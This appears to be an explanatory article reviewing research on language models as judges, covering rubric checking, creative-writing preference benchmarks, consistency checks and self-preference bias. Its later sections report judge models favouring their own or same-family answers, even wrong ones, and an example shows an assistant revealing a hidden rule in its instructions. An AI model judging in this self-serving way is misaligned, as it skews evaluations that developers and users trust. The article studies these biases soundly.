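Mao and colleagues found the reverse in mathematics, where judges graded models' solutions more accurately than students'. A plausible reason is that students' and models' answers have different flaws that a judge can miss. Students skip steps in mathematics, and a judge may fill them in. A weak legal answer from a language model can have all the expected headings and terms but argue from the wrong statute, which Nagl and colleagues identify as a typical failure of open models.

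That difference could also help explain why the Polish and German results are so far apart. All three Polish texts came from language models and were poor, so GPT-4o had only hard cases to grade. Two-thirds of the German solutions came from people, some with help from AI, and they ranged widely in quality. The two studies also used different judges, and the German team had developed its rubric and prompt together for grading these solutions. With so many differences, it isn't possible to tell how much each one mattered.

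The German judge is more dependable for comparing groups than for grading individuals, whose scores can be off by 11 points. It estimated that people who used AI scored 15.7 points higher than those who didn't, and the human reviewers put the difference at about 14 on their smaller sample. All five alternative judges ranked the 12 language models in the benchmark in nearly the same order as GPT-5.4-mini did.

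### Checking one criterion at a time

If a rubric consists of yes/no criteria, the judge only has to decide whether the text meets each one, not how much credit a partly correct attempt deserves. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, which tests this step in isolation by giving the judge one criterion and one long text.

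In 1,615 of the 2,458 test items, the text is a research report that a language model wrote to answer a question. These reports average about 7,100 tokens. The other 843 items use logs of a model reading files, running tools and changing code in a software project. The logs average 49,400 tokens, and many criteria concern how the model worked, such as whether it followed the project's rules.

Two groups of people independently labelled every item. They agreed on 90.4% of items (kappa 0.81), and the team settled the rest by going back to the text. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria the text meets and its accuracy on criteria the text doesn't meet. Guessing scores 50%, as does marking every criterion as met.

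| Judge | Research reports | Coding logs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| Human labellers | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best judges were about as accurate as the human labellers. A small recent model, Qwen3.5-9B, came within 7 points of the best judge on reports but trailed by 18 on coding logs. The logs are longer, and the evidence in them is often scattered. To confirm that a model always used a tool correctly, the judge has to find every use of that tool. Some strong judges also did badly on criteria about tool use. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% on these, compared with 87.8% on criteria about planning and tracking progress.

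Format criteria were the easiest to check in research reports. GPT-5.4 scored 95.1% on them and 86.4% on criteria about logic, such as whether the report's reasoning meets a stated condition.

A judge can also answer a broader question than the one in the criterion. In a simplified example, a coding assistant has hidden instructions not to reveal passwords and not to mention this rule. When a user asks for a secret key, the assistant refuses but says it has a strict rule against revealing secrets. The criterion is whether the assistant avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The judge marked it as met because the assistant had kept the key secret, but the correct label is "not met" because the assistant had disclosed the rule.

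Checking criteria one by one makes the judge reread the whole text each time, which takes nearly a million tokens for a log of 49,400 tokens and 20 criteria. Giving the judge several criteria at once uses fewer tokens, but Peng and colleagues found that it makes the judge somewhat less accurate. Taking a majority vote over repeated verdicts made judges more accurate, though each additional vote helped less, as one would expect if some of the errors are random. If a judge is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, three votes raise its accuracy to 90% and five to 94%. Voting can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time, as with the smallest Qwen3 on LLMBar.

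How much the remaining errors matter depends on how the developer combines the verdicts. Suppose a judge is right on 95% of criteria, whether or not the text meets them, and a report meets 15 out of 20. On average, the judge will credit 15 × 0.95 + 5 × 0.05 = 14.5 criteria, close to the true 15, and adding criteria would make the total score steadier. But if a report had to meet all 20 criteria to be accepted, a perfect report would pass only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰) if the errors were independent, and adding criteria would lower that rate further.

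### Criteria that need outside knowledge

The high scores on RuVerBench apply to criteria that a judge can check against the text it is given. Before building the benchmark, Peng and colleagues removed criteria that depended on missing outside information, called for a subjective preference, or combined several conditions. For example, they excluded criteria that asked for the "most up-to-date" information without giving a date or source. About 6% of the original criteria were too ambiguous or impossible to verify.

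The wording of a criterion can determine how much the judge needs to know. A judge can check "The report gives the date of the treaty" just by reading the report, but it must know the date to check "The report gives the correct date of the treaty". "The report dates the treaty to 1994" again requires only reading, because the criterion states the date. A rubric made of criteria like this last one works like a set of small reference answers, so even a less capable judge can apply it.

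The Polish criterion for legal provisions was of the second kind. GPT-4o had to judge whether the text used "existing, necessary and applicable laws". The correct analysis in the prompt could help it decide which laws were necessary, but to check whether an unfamiliar article exists, it would have needed to remember the statute or look it up. The models that wrote the judgments had a search tool, but GPT-4o marked them without one. An examiner could split this criterion into narrower ones, such as whether the text applies a particular article to a particular fact, and use ordinary software to check that every cited article exists.

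Narrow criteria, however, cover only what the rubric's author thought of. A research report can meet all 20 of its criteria and still contain a false statement that none of them covers. To catch it, a judge would have to check claims outside the rubric, without a reference for any of them.

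## Creative writing and other comparisons with no single right answer

Two careful readers can prefer different short stories from the same pair without either being wrong. A judge's accuracy on such a pair therefore depends on whether the correct answer is taken to be one reader's choice, the majority's or an expert's. The judge could also be scored on how closely it matches the full spread of readers' opinions.

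Suppose that 60% of readers prefer story A and 40% prefer story B. A judge that always picks A agrees with the majority every time, but with a randomly chosen reader only 60% of the time. No judge can beat 60% by that measure, so a score of 60% doesn't mean the judge is bad. Two random readers agree even less often, 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. If the correct answer is the majority vote of three random readers, A wins about 65% of the votes, so the highest possible score is about 65%. If the correct answer comes from an expert who prefers B, a judge that always picks A scores 0%.

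To match the spread of opinion, a judge has to report how divided readers are. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the share of readers who chose option $i$ and $q_i$ is the probability the judge gives it. A perfect match scores 0. For the two stories, a judge that gives A a 99% chance names the readers' favourite but scores 1.18. A judge that gives A 45% names the wrong favourite but scores only 0.05.

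The two standards also ranked models differently on real votes from MT-Bench. GPT-4o named the most common human verdict 68.5% of the time, but its divergence was 2.48. A version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to match the votes did so only 63.6% of the time, but had a lower divergence of 0.68. Some MT-Bench pairs have only one vote, though, so their "spread" is one person's choice. Most of Qwen's improvement in divergence came from ordinary training on the most common vote, which cut it from 3.36 to 0.83.

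### Removing correctness from the comparison

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a benchmark designed to test judges on taste alone. Two writing instructors drafted briefs for 51 kinds of text, from fantasy stories to slogans and product manuals, and Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded them. One brief asks for a nostalgic poem about the broken refrigerator in a grandmother's kitchen. Twenty language models each wrote five responses to every brief, and an automatic filter removed responses with factual errors, serious grammatical errors or clear departures from the brief.

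Eleven trained annotators scored the remaining texts from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative enough to publish. The team kept a pair if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too far apart. This left 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese ones.

The two-of-three rule is weaker than it sounds. When three people each choose between two texts, at least two always agree, so the rule removes a pair only if some annotators scored the texts equally. Ying and colleagues don't report how often a new reader would make the same choice, so nobody knows the highest score a judge could reach. Judges could also use length as a cue, since the preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although the medians are closer, at 962 and 792.

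The table gives the average accuracy for each type of model, with the lowest and highest scores in brackets. Guessing gives 50%.

| Type of model | English | Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompted judges (14) | 55% (46–69%) | 52% (42–63%) |
| Reward models that only output a score (4) | 52% (47–63%) | 53% (51–56%) |
| Reward models that reason first (3) | 67% (57–82%) | 62% (50–73%) |

The paper's abstract reports a score of 81.8% for reward models that reason first, but only one of the three reached that score, and only in English. The other two, from the same series, scored between 50% and 63%. The results also probably contain a copying error, because two score-only models from different developers have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres.

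Ying and colleagues call the prompted judges' average indistinguishable from chance, but some individual judges scored well above or below chance. With 1,200 pairs, the standard error is about 1.4 points, so Doubao-1.5-Pro, a ByteDance model that scored 68.7% in English, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 65.7%, were clearly above chance. OpenAI's o3 was close to chance in English, at 48.1%, but well below it in Chinese, at 42.0%. A judge that guessed would be very unlikely to score 42% on 600 pairs, so either o3 tended to prefer the texts that the annotators rejected, or it lost points through unreadable replies.

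### Different genres, different annotators

The prompted judges' scores also varied by genre, and the pattern changed with the language. These are averages over the 14 judges for the five largest genres:

| Genre | English | Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functional documents | 62% | 46% |
| Promotional writing | 60% | 38% |
| Non-fiction | 56% | 61% |
| Fiction | 53% | 66% |
| Humour | 49% | 45% |

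Functional documents were easier to judge than fiction in only one of the two languages. In Chinese, fiction was the easiest genre, and all 14 judges scored below 50% on promotional writing. The judges seem to share a taste in Chinese advertising that differs from these annotators' taste. The two languages had different annotators and different texts, and either could explain the reversal.

Ying and colleagues emphasise even larger swings, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro's 80.0% on English poetry and 34.8% on English scripts. But the printed percentages imply small samples, with about 25 pairs of English poems, 23 pairs of English scripts and only 11 pairs of Chinese poems. A single pair of Chinese poems moves the score for that genre by 9 points.

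### Stories ranked by Reddit votes

Judges did better on *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), which is built from stories posted on a Reddit writing forum. Users there respond to a shared prompt and vote for the stories they like. In each of the 2,480 pairs of stories, the correct choice is the one with clearly more votes. That story was also posted later, so it didn't win just by having more time to collect votes.

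The best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the more popular story 73% of the time. GPT-4.1 scored 70%, and the smallest open models scored 58% to 60%. Reward models trained on 43,827 older pairs from the same forum reached 78%. They probably learned something about the taste of the forum's users as well as about good writing. In some prompts, Fein and colleagues asked the judges which story would get more Reddit votes rather than which was better.

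The same model can do well on one benchmark and poorly on the other. DeepSeek-R1 agreed with the Reddit voters on 71% of pairs, but with Ying and colleagues' annotators on 41% of English fiction pairs. The benchmarks differ in their texts as well as their readers, since people wrote the Reddit stories and language models wrote the others. Neither figure can be treated as the model's accuracy on fiction in general.

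Fein and colleagues tested whether the trained reward model's preferences held for new stories. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories each for 40 prompts. The reward model picked the best and the worst story for each prompt, and 46 people compared them, with 10 to 13 voting on each pair. They chose the story the model had picked as best 57% of the time and the other story 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance.

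Fein and colleagues see the remaining disagreement as room for improvement, but we can't tell from the overall figure how much room there is. If readers split about 57 to 41 on every pair, the reward model picked the majority's favourite every time and couldn't have done better. If readers strongly agreed with it on some pairs and strongly disagreed on others, a better judge could have scored much higher. The votes on each pair would help distinguish these cases.

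### Does reasoning help a judge of taste?

More reasoning corrected many wrong verdicts on JudgeBench's logic puzzles, but it has had no such effect on writing. Across the prompted judges in WritingPreferenceBench, Ying and colleagues found almost no correlation between reasoning ability and accuracy (0.08). On LitBench, DeepSeek-R1 scored 71% and DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length, scored 70%.

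Fein and colleagues also trained reward models to explain their choice before making it, and accuracy fell from 78% to 72%. They suggest that the explanations add noise. The models may instead have learned GPT-4.1's preferences, because they were trained on explanations written by GPT-4.1, which scored only 70% itself.

A more recent test compared the same model with and without reasoning. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, used 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench and averaged each judge's accuracy over both answer orders. Qwen3-32B scored 61.6% without reasoning and 63.9% with it, a difference of about six pairs. The other judges, including GPT-5.2 and Kimi-K2.6, scored between 51% and 59%, so judging these pairs is still difficult for newer models.

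Giving the judges written criteria didn't help either. Their average accuracy on these pairs was 57.7% without a rubric and 57.8% with one. By contrast, a rubric raised average accuracy on one set of research reports in the same study from 55% to 71%. Neither approach helped on these pairs, probably because there is little to work out. Reasoning can solve a logic puzzle, but it can't determine how much a surprising ending is worth compared with a believable character. A rubric can list both qualities without specifying how these particular readers weigh them.

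### What can be checked without knowing the right answer

Some of a judge's mistakes can be detected even when nobody knows which text is better. Its verdict shouldn't change when the two texts swap places. Its preferences should be transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it should also prefer A to C. And if it scores the texts separately, the one it prefers in a direct comparison should have the higher score.

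*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* applied these checks to 13 judges and 650 questions, most of them ordinary requests to a chat assistant. Each question had six answers, and the judges saw all 15 pairs of answers in both orders. In the harder version, one model wrote all six answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent judge, gave conflicting verdicts on 25% of these pairs, and GPT-5-Chat on 44%.

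The study measures incoherence as the smallest number of verdicts, out of 30, that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.1. It gave conflicting verdicts on a quarter of the 15 pairs when the order of the answers was swapped, and each of those pairs needs at least one change, which accounts for 3.75 of the 4.1. Answer order therefore explains nearly all of the incoherence, and there is little sign that Gemini also had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

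Scoring two answers separately often gave a different result from comparing them directly. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two methods agreed on 69% of the easier pairs but only 33% of the harder ones, about what guessing among "first", "second" and "tie" would give. Ties probably explain many of the conflicts, since a judge that gives two similar answers the same score can still pick one when it has to choose.

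Judges were more consistent when they wrote their own criteria once for each question and used them for every pair. This led to 16% fewer conflicts between a judge's verdicts on the same pair shown in both orders. The study concludes that judges otherwise change their standards from pair to pair. More reasoning also made one open model, gpt-oss-120b, more consistent, so reasoning can improve consistency without bringing verdicts closer to readers' tastes.

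### Repairing inconsistent verdicts

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, tried to remove such contradictions without retraining the judge. One part of their method averages the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge assigns to it. Suppose a judge gives one story a 60% chance of deserving 4 points and a 40% chance of deserving 5, and gives another a 90% chance of 4 and a 10% chance of 3. If the judge reports only the most likely score, both stories get 4. Averaging gives them 4.4 and 3.9, which preserves the difference between them. Wang and colleagues also had the judge score on a 100-point scale, then converted the result to a five-point scale.

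For direct comparisons, they added up the judge's probabilities from both answer orders. If the judge gives story A a 70% chance of being better in one order and 40% in the other, and gives story B 20% and 50%, A wins by 1.1 to 0.7. The usual method would record a tie because each order produced a different winner.

With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, the share of pairs whose scores and comparisons conflicted fell from 23.3% to 14.9%. The share of five-answer groups with a transitivity violation fell from 15.2% to 4.4%. Accuracy against human-checked labels improved much less, from 80.4% to 81.6%.

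Ties help explain the gap between these improvements. Wang and colleagues count a violation when a judge rates A equal to B and B equal to C, but prefers A to C, and they found that most violations involved ties. Such verdicts can be reasonable. For example, someone may not taste the difference between one and two spoonfuls of sugar in a large pot of coffee, or between two and three, but may notice the difference between one and three. Breaking the ties removes the violation without providing any new information about the answers.

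A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 was a less consistent judge than the ordinary version. Before the repair, it had violations in 64% of five-answer groups, compared with 37% for the ordinary version. Wang and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics damaged its ability to judge. This result is compatible with the one for gpt-oss-120b, because that comparison used the same model throughout and changed only its reasoning effort.

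### Consistent and wrong

A judge that always prefers the longer text passes all of these consistency checks. Swapping the texts doesn't change their lengths, if A is longer than B and B is longer than C then A is longer than C, and word counts used as scores always agree with direct comparisons. Before Fein and colleagues balanced the lengths in LitBench, the more popular story was the longer one in 65% of pairs, so this judge would have scored 65%. On the balanced pairs it would be just as consistent but would score about 50%.

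Real judges can also be more consistent without being more accurate. In the test by Chen, Dong and colleagues, Kimi-K2.6 reversed its choice on only 10.6% of the writing pairs when the texts swapped places, the lowest rate of any judge, and its accuracy was 55.9%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reversed its choice on 62.0% of pairs but was slightly more accurate, at 58.4%.

As in JudgeBench, the average accuracy counts a pair as half right if the judge's choice reverses when the texts are swapped. These figures can therefore be used to work out how often each judge was right when its choice stayed the same. If neither judge declared ties, Kimi was right on about 57% of those pairs and DeepSeek on about 72%. DeepSeek was less consistent than Kimi but right more often when it was consistent, perhaps because its choice stayed the same after the swap only when the difference between the texts was large.

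*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* argues that consistency can still stand in for accuracy. Contradictory verdicts can't all be right, so a judge must have made at least as many errors as the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to make them consistent. The more inconsistent of the paper's 13 judges also tended to make more errors on two benchmarks with known answers (correlations of 0.80 and 0.89 for conflicts between the two orders). But a perfectly consistent judge can still be wrong, as the length judge shows. The correlations also come from benchmarks where most pairs have a clearly better answer, so they may not hold for fiction.

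### Is agreeing with readers enough?

The case for using language-model judges on matters of taste is that people also disagree with each other. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with human voters slightly more often than the voters agreed with each other. A judge can do this by usually siding with the majority. For a developer who wants to know which of two chatbots most people will like, such a judge may be as useful as another human rater, and far cheaper.

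Creative writing lacks equally direct evidence, because neither WritingPreferenceBench nor LitBench reports how often two readers make the same choice. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* does compare models with people, using 20 graduate students who judged answers to 50 of its questions. On the harder pairs, the students' verdicts conflicted 33% of the time when the order of the answers was swapped, more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro's did. But different students judged the two orders, so the 33% includes ordinary differences of opinion, while Gemini's rate reflects only conflicts between its own verdicts.

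*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) separates reliability, which means getting stable results, from validity, which means measuring the intended quality. Researchers usually defend a judge's validity by showing that its scores correlate with human ratings, but critics argue that this proves little if the human ratings are not valid themselves.

Chehbouni and colleagues use SummEval, a popular set of human ratings of news summaries, to illustrate the problem. Its annotators compared five summaries at a time and rated their fluency from 1 to 5, with fluency defined as well-written and grammatical individual sentences. One later study gave its judge a different definition and a scale of 1 to 3. Another gave no definition and asked the judge either to pick the more fluent of two summaries or to give a score from 1 to 10. Both studies compared their results with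 the same human ratings, even though they had asked the judge a different question from the one the annotators answered.

In creative writing, what counts as quality depends partly on who the raters are. Ying and colleagues' annotators rewarded originality and publishable prose, while Reddit voters rewarded whatever they enjoyed, which in the stories Fein and colleagues read was often a twist or a joke. A judge could be valid for one purpose and not the other. Even a judge that perfectly predicted the majority's choice would be a poor guide for a literary magazine with unusual tastes, and a model trained to score well with that judge would learn nothing from the 40% of readers who preferred the other story.

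## Whether judges favour their own answers or simply cannot tell

A language model that chooses its own story over another model's may have written the better story, or one that suits its taste. It may also be unable to tell which is better and have picked its own by chance. Self-preference means only a model's extra tendency to favour its own output over an equally good one by another model. A leaderboard whose judge has this tendency gives the judge's developer an unfair advantage.

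In the MT-Bench experiments, Zheng and colleagues compared the win rates that model judges and human voters gave each model. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they had too little data to call this bias. They also saw no easy way to run a controlled test, because rewriting an answer in another model's style tends to change its quality.

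*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tests whether models prefer their own writing because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarised news articles. Each model was given one of its own summaries beside one by another model or a person. In one task it had to pick the better summary, and in another the one it had written. GPT-4 recognised its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

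Differences in quality can't fully explain why the models preferred their own summaries. If GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 judged by the same standard, and GPT-4 preferred its own summaries to GPT-3.5's 60% of the time, GPT-3.5 should prefer its own 40% of the time, for a total of 100%. The total was above 100% for every pair of models. Each model may have recognised its own work, or it may just have written the kind of summary it rates highly.

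To test whether models prefer their own summaries because they recognise them, Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify the summaries they had written. The models then did so more than 90% of the time. The better a model became at this, the more strongly it preferred its own summaries. The researchers acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference.

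They also labelled each summary with its source, sometimes falsely. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own label, even when another model had written it. The labels made no clear difference on the other set, or for Llama 2 on either set. Llama 2's choices depended mostly on the order of the summaries, since it reversed 89% of its preferences when they swapped places, compared with 25% for GPT-4.

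### Deserved and undeserved preference

News summaries have no answer key, so nobody could tell which of these preferences were mistakes. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025; not the 2026 paper that treats a judge as a hidden solver) used questions with known answers. Eleven open models each compared their own answers with those of seven other models on MATH500 (500 problems from MATH), MMLU and the Python exercises of MBPP-Plus. When exactly one of the two answers was correct, the researchers could tell whether a judge was right to choose its own.

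On MATH500, when Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer from such a pair, that answer was correct 97% of the time. Chen and colleagues conclude that strong models prefer their own answers mostly for good reason. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% of the time on MMLU.

The 97% is weaker evidence than it seems. If a strong model's own answer is the correct one in 95 of 100 such pairs, it could judge with 95% accuracy by always choosing its own answer, without reading either. The same problem affects the correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 that Chen and colleagues found between accuracy at solving and accuracy at judging. One answer in every pair was the judge's own, so a judge that always chose its own answer would also judge more accurately as it got better at solving.

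The 86% figure doesn't have this problem, since a judge that always chose its own answer would score 100% on that measure. But it doesn't prove favouritism either. A judge that repeats its earlier mistake will prefer an answer containing that mistake, whoever wrote the answer, and a judge that guesses will choose its own wrong answer half the time.

### Replacing the judge's answer with another model's

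Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, measured how much of this undeserved preference depends on who wrote the answer. On questions where a judge's answer was worse than an opponent's, they replaced the judge's answer with a third model's answer that was also worse. The question and the opponent's answer stayed the same, but the judge no longer had an answer of its own to prefer.

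Let $p_{\text{own}}$ be the probability that the judge picks its own worse answer over the opponent's, and $p_{\text{sub}}$ the probability that it picks the substitute over the same opponent's answer. The undeserved preference is the average of $p_{\text{own}}$, and the part that could be self-preference is

$$\text{excess} = \text{average of } (p_{\text{own}} - p_{\text{sub}}).$$

The researchers averaged each probability over both answer orders, and over all the substitutes when a question had several.

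AlpacaEval consists of open-ended requests to a chat assistant and has no answer key. Roytburg and colleagues therefore used data from *Beyond the Surface* by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in which a majority vote of three other models decides which answer is worse. Qwen2.5-7B gave its own worse answers an average probability of 37.6% and the substitutes 32.7%, an excess of only 4.9 points. Gemma-2-9B gave its own worse answers 43.5% and the substitutes 20.6%, an excess of 22.9 points.

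The table shows these two cases with four others. The substitute column comes from subtracting the excess from the undeserved preference.

| Judge | Test | Own worse answer | Substitute | Excess (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AlpacaEval | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AlpacaEval | 37.6% | 32.7% | 4.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 20.6% | 22.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 |
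| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |

Qwen2.5-0.5B has the highest undeserved preference of the three AlpacaEval judges in the table, but it seems to be guessing. It gives the worse of two answers about a 50% chance of being better, whether or not it wrote that answer.

### How much of the preference disappears

Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test on data from four earlier studies, including those by Panickssery and colleagues and by Chen, Wei and colleagues. They report that, on average, a judge's uncertainty about the answers accounts for 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

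Their abstract, however, states that 51% of the earlier findings remain statistically significant, "covering 89.6% of total self-preference probability mass", which suggests that those findings contained nearly all of the self-preference. The tables don't support this reading. Of the 54 combinations of judge and test they list, 28 (52%) still show a significant excess. The 89.6% is the average percentage by which undeserved preference fell across 50 of the 54, significant or not. The other four are GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the two sets of news summaries, and including them raises the average to 93.5%.

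An average of percentage falls can mislead, because a judge that favoured the substitutes over its own answers counts as a fall of more than 100%. But the average probabilities give much the same result. Over the 50 combinations, judges gave an average probability of about 39% to their own worse answers and about 34% to the substitutes. The 5-point difference is roughly an eighth of the 39%.

The test assumes that the substitutes are about as bad as the judge's own answers, but the researchers know only that both are worse than the opponent's. This matters less on questions with a right answer, because both are wrong. It could matter a great deal for the news summaries, where GPT-4 gave the substitutes 18 to 23 points more than its own work. Those substitutes came from newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, and may have been better. The negative result therefore doesn't show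 that Panickssery and colleagues were wrong about GPT-4.

### What remains, and for which judges

The remaining excess is largest in the bigger models. On MMLU, it rises steadily with the size of the Qwen2.5 judge, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 10.3 at 7 billion, 12.9 at 14 billion, 17.1 at 32 billion and 19.3 at 72 billion. On AlpacaEval, the three smallest Qwen judges show no excess, while those with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters show 4.9, 9.2 and 11.9 points. Mathematics is less clear. Qwen2.5-72B has an excess of 20 points on MATH500, but that result includes only 20 wrong answers, and seven of the eleven judges have no excess at all. (The paper's text puts this number at five, but its table shows seven.)

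An excess could still arise without favouritism towards the author. Suppose a judge wrongly believes that the answer to a question is B, so it writes B and also prefers B when judging. A substitute that gives D is just as wrong but does not match the judge's mistaken belief. To check for this, Roytburg and colleagues used only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. Averaged over MATH500, MMLU and MBPP+, Qwen2.5-72B's excess fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points, Qwen2.5-32B's stayed at about 12, and Llama-3.3-70B's rose from 4.4 to 13.5. These three judges therefore seem to prefer something about their own working or wording as well as their own conclusions.

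For most of the smaller judges, by contrast, the average excess was close to zero or negative with either kind of substitute. Their mistakes seem to come more from difficulty telling answers apart than from favouring their own.

### Does reasoning first reduce it?

Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before giving a verdict, and least often when they were models trained to reason at length. But better judging would have this effect even if the judge's favouritism hadn't changed. Roytburg and colleagues therefore measured the excess for five judges that reasoned step by step. Each cell gives the excess in points without reasoning, followed by the excess with it:

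| Judge | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.7 / −7.3 | 0.3 / −12.2 | 1.0 / 0.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.8 / 4.4 | 23.3 / 9.7 | 9.0 / 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.4 / 18.9 | 10.3 / −4.8 | 6.6 / 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −2.8 / 18.4 | 12.9 / 10.3 | 6.9 / 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.4 / 8.3 | 17.1 / 10.3 | 0.5 / 2.3 |

Roytburg and colleagues call the results inconsistent and write that self-preference rose on MMLU. The uncorrected figures did rise for four of the five judges, but the excess fell for all five. On code, the excess fell for four of the five. On mathematics, it rose for three, including a rise of 21 points for Qwen2.5-14B. Perhaps a judge that works through a mathematics problem has more chances to repeat its earlier mistake.

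These comparisons are rough because the two conditions cover different numbers of cases. Qwen2.5-7B's MATH500 figures, for example, come from 29 wrong answers without reasoning and 148 with it. Reasoning appears to help on MMLU and code, but a developer can't rely on it to remove the excess.

### Judges and their relatives

A developer might avoid self-preference by choosing a judge that wrote none of the answers, but that judge could still favour models from its own family, which often share training data and methods. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Judges Matters* with two sizes of model from each of four families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. The judges compared pairs of answers to 194 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders, and none saw its own answers.

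The gap between a judge's support for its own family's answers and its support for other families' answers mostly reflected answer quality. The gap was 16.0 points for the Qwen judge, which made it look heavily biased, and −0.4 for the Yi judge, which made it look unbiased. But Qwen's answers were the best of the four families' and Yi's were the worst.

Awuni and colleagues instead compared the support each family's answers received from different judges. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support, while the other three judges gave them an average of 54.4%. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7%, and the others gave them an average of 42.1%. Both families therefore had an advantage of 7.6 points with their own judge, compared with 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama.

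The true preference may be stronger than measured. The judges reversed 55.4% of their verdicts when the answers swapped places, and Awuni and colleagues counted each reversal as half a win for each side, which hides any family preference on those pairs.

One possible cause is familiar wording, which a judge can favour without recognising who wrote it. On average, judges gave each token roughly twice the probability when the answer came from their own model family. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for this, the estimated family effect shrank by 61%, though they don't claim that predictability causes the preference. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a 2024 paper, had already linked GPT-4's preference for its own answers to familiar text.

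Judges may also favour answers that reflect beliefs they share, and models from different families can share beliefs. Awuni and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Goel and colleagues that judges favour models that behave like them. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models that shared their mistakes, especially models from the judge's own company. Because Awuni and colleagues' prompts have no answer key, their results can't separate agreement with an answer's content from a preference for familiar wording.

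Hiding the models' names does not stop judges from favouring their own answers, nor does it help them tell which answer is correct. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Hiding the names reduced this bias by only about 8%.

### When the judge has the right answer

If judges favour answers from their own model family partly because they can't tell which answer is right, a clear reference answer should reduce the effect. *PUZZLING-BENCH* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with recent models on 255 riddles, ciphers and other puzzles from a website where people set puzzles for one another. The reference for each puzzle was the answer its setter had marked as correct. A program accepted answers that matched the reference exactly, and a judge decided the rest.

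Three judges, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, graded answers from nine models. Any two judges agreed on 95% to 97% of verdicts, and changing the judge moved no model's score by more than 1.6 points. To test whether judges favoured models from their own company, Sharma and colleagues compared each judge's scores for those models with the average of the other two judges' scores. The differences were +0.3 points for Opus 4.8, −0.1 for Opus 5.5 and +0.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

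Two of the three judges are Claude models, so if both favoured Claude's answers equally, this comparison would show only half the effect. Doubling the measured effect would still leave it well under a point. The exact matches supplied between 45% and 60% of each model's correct answers, which also limits how much any judge could change a score.

The team's first set of references was less reliable. A program had copied the first hidden passage of each accepted answer, which was sometimes only a step towards the solution. For one puzzle, the reference read "B and A in a Bacon cipher", when the solution was "TRON". With these references, Opus 4.8 gave Claude models a bonus of 1.4 points. Sharma and colleagues conclude that a judge can favour its own family only when the reference is unclear.

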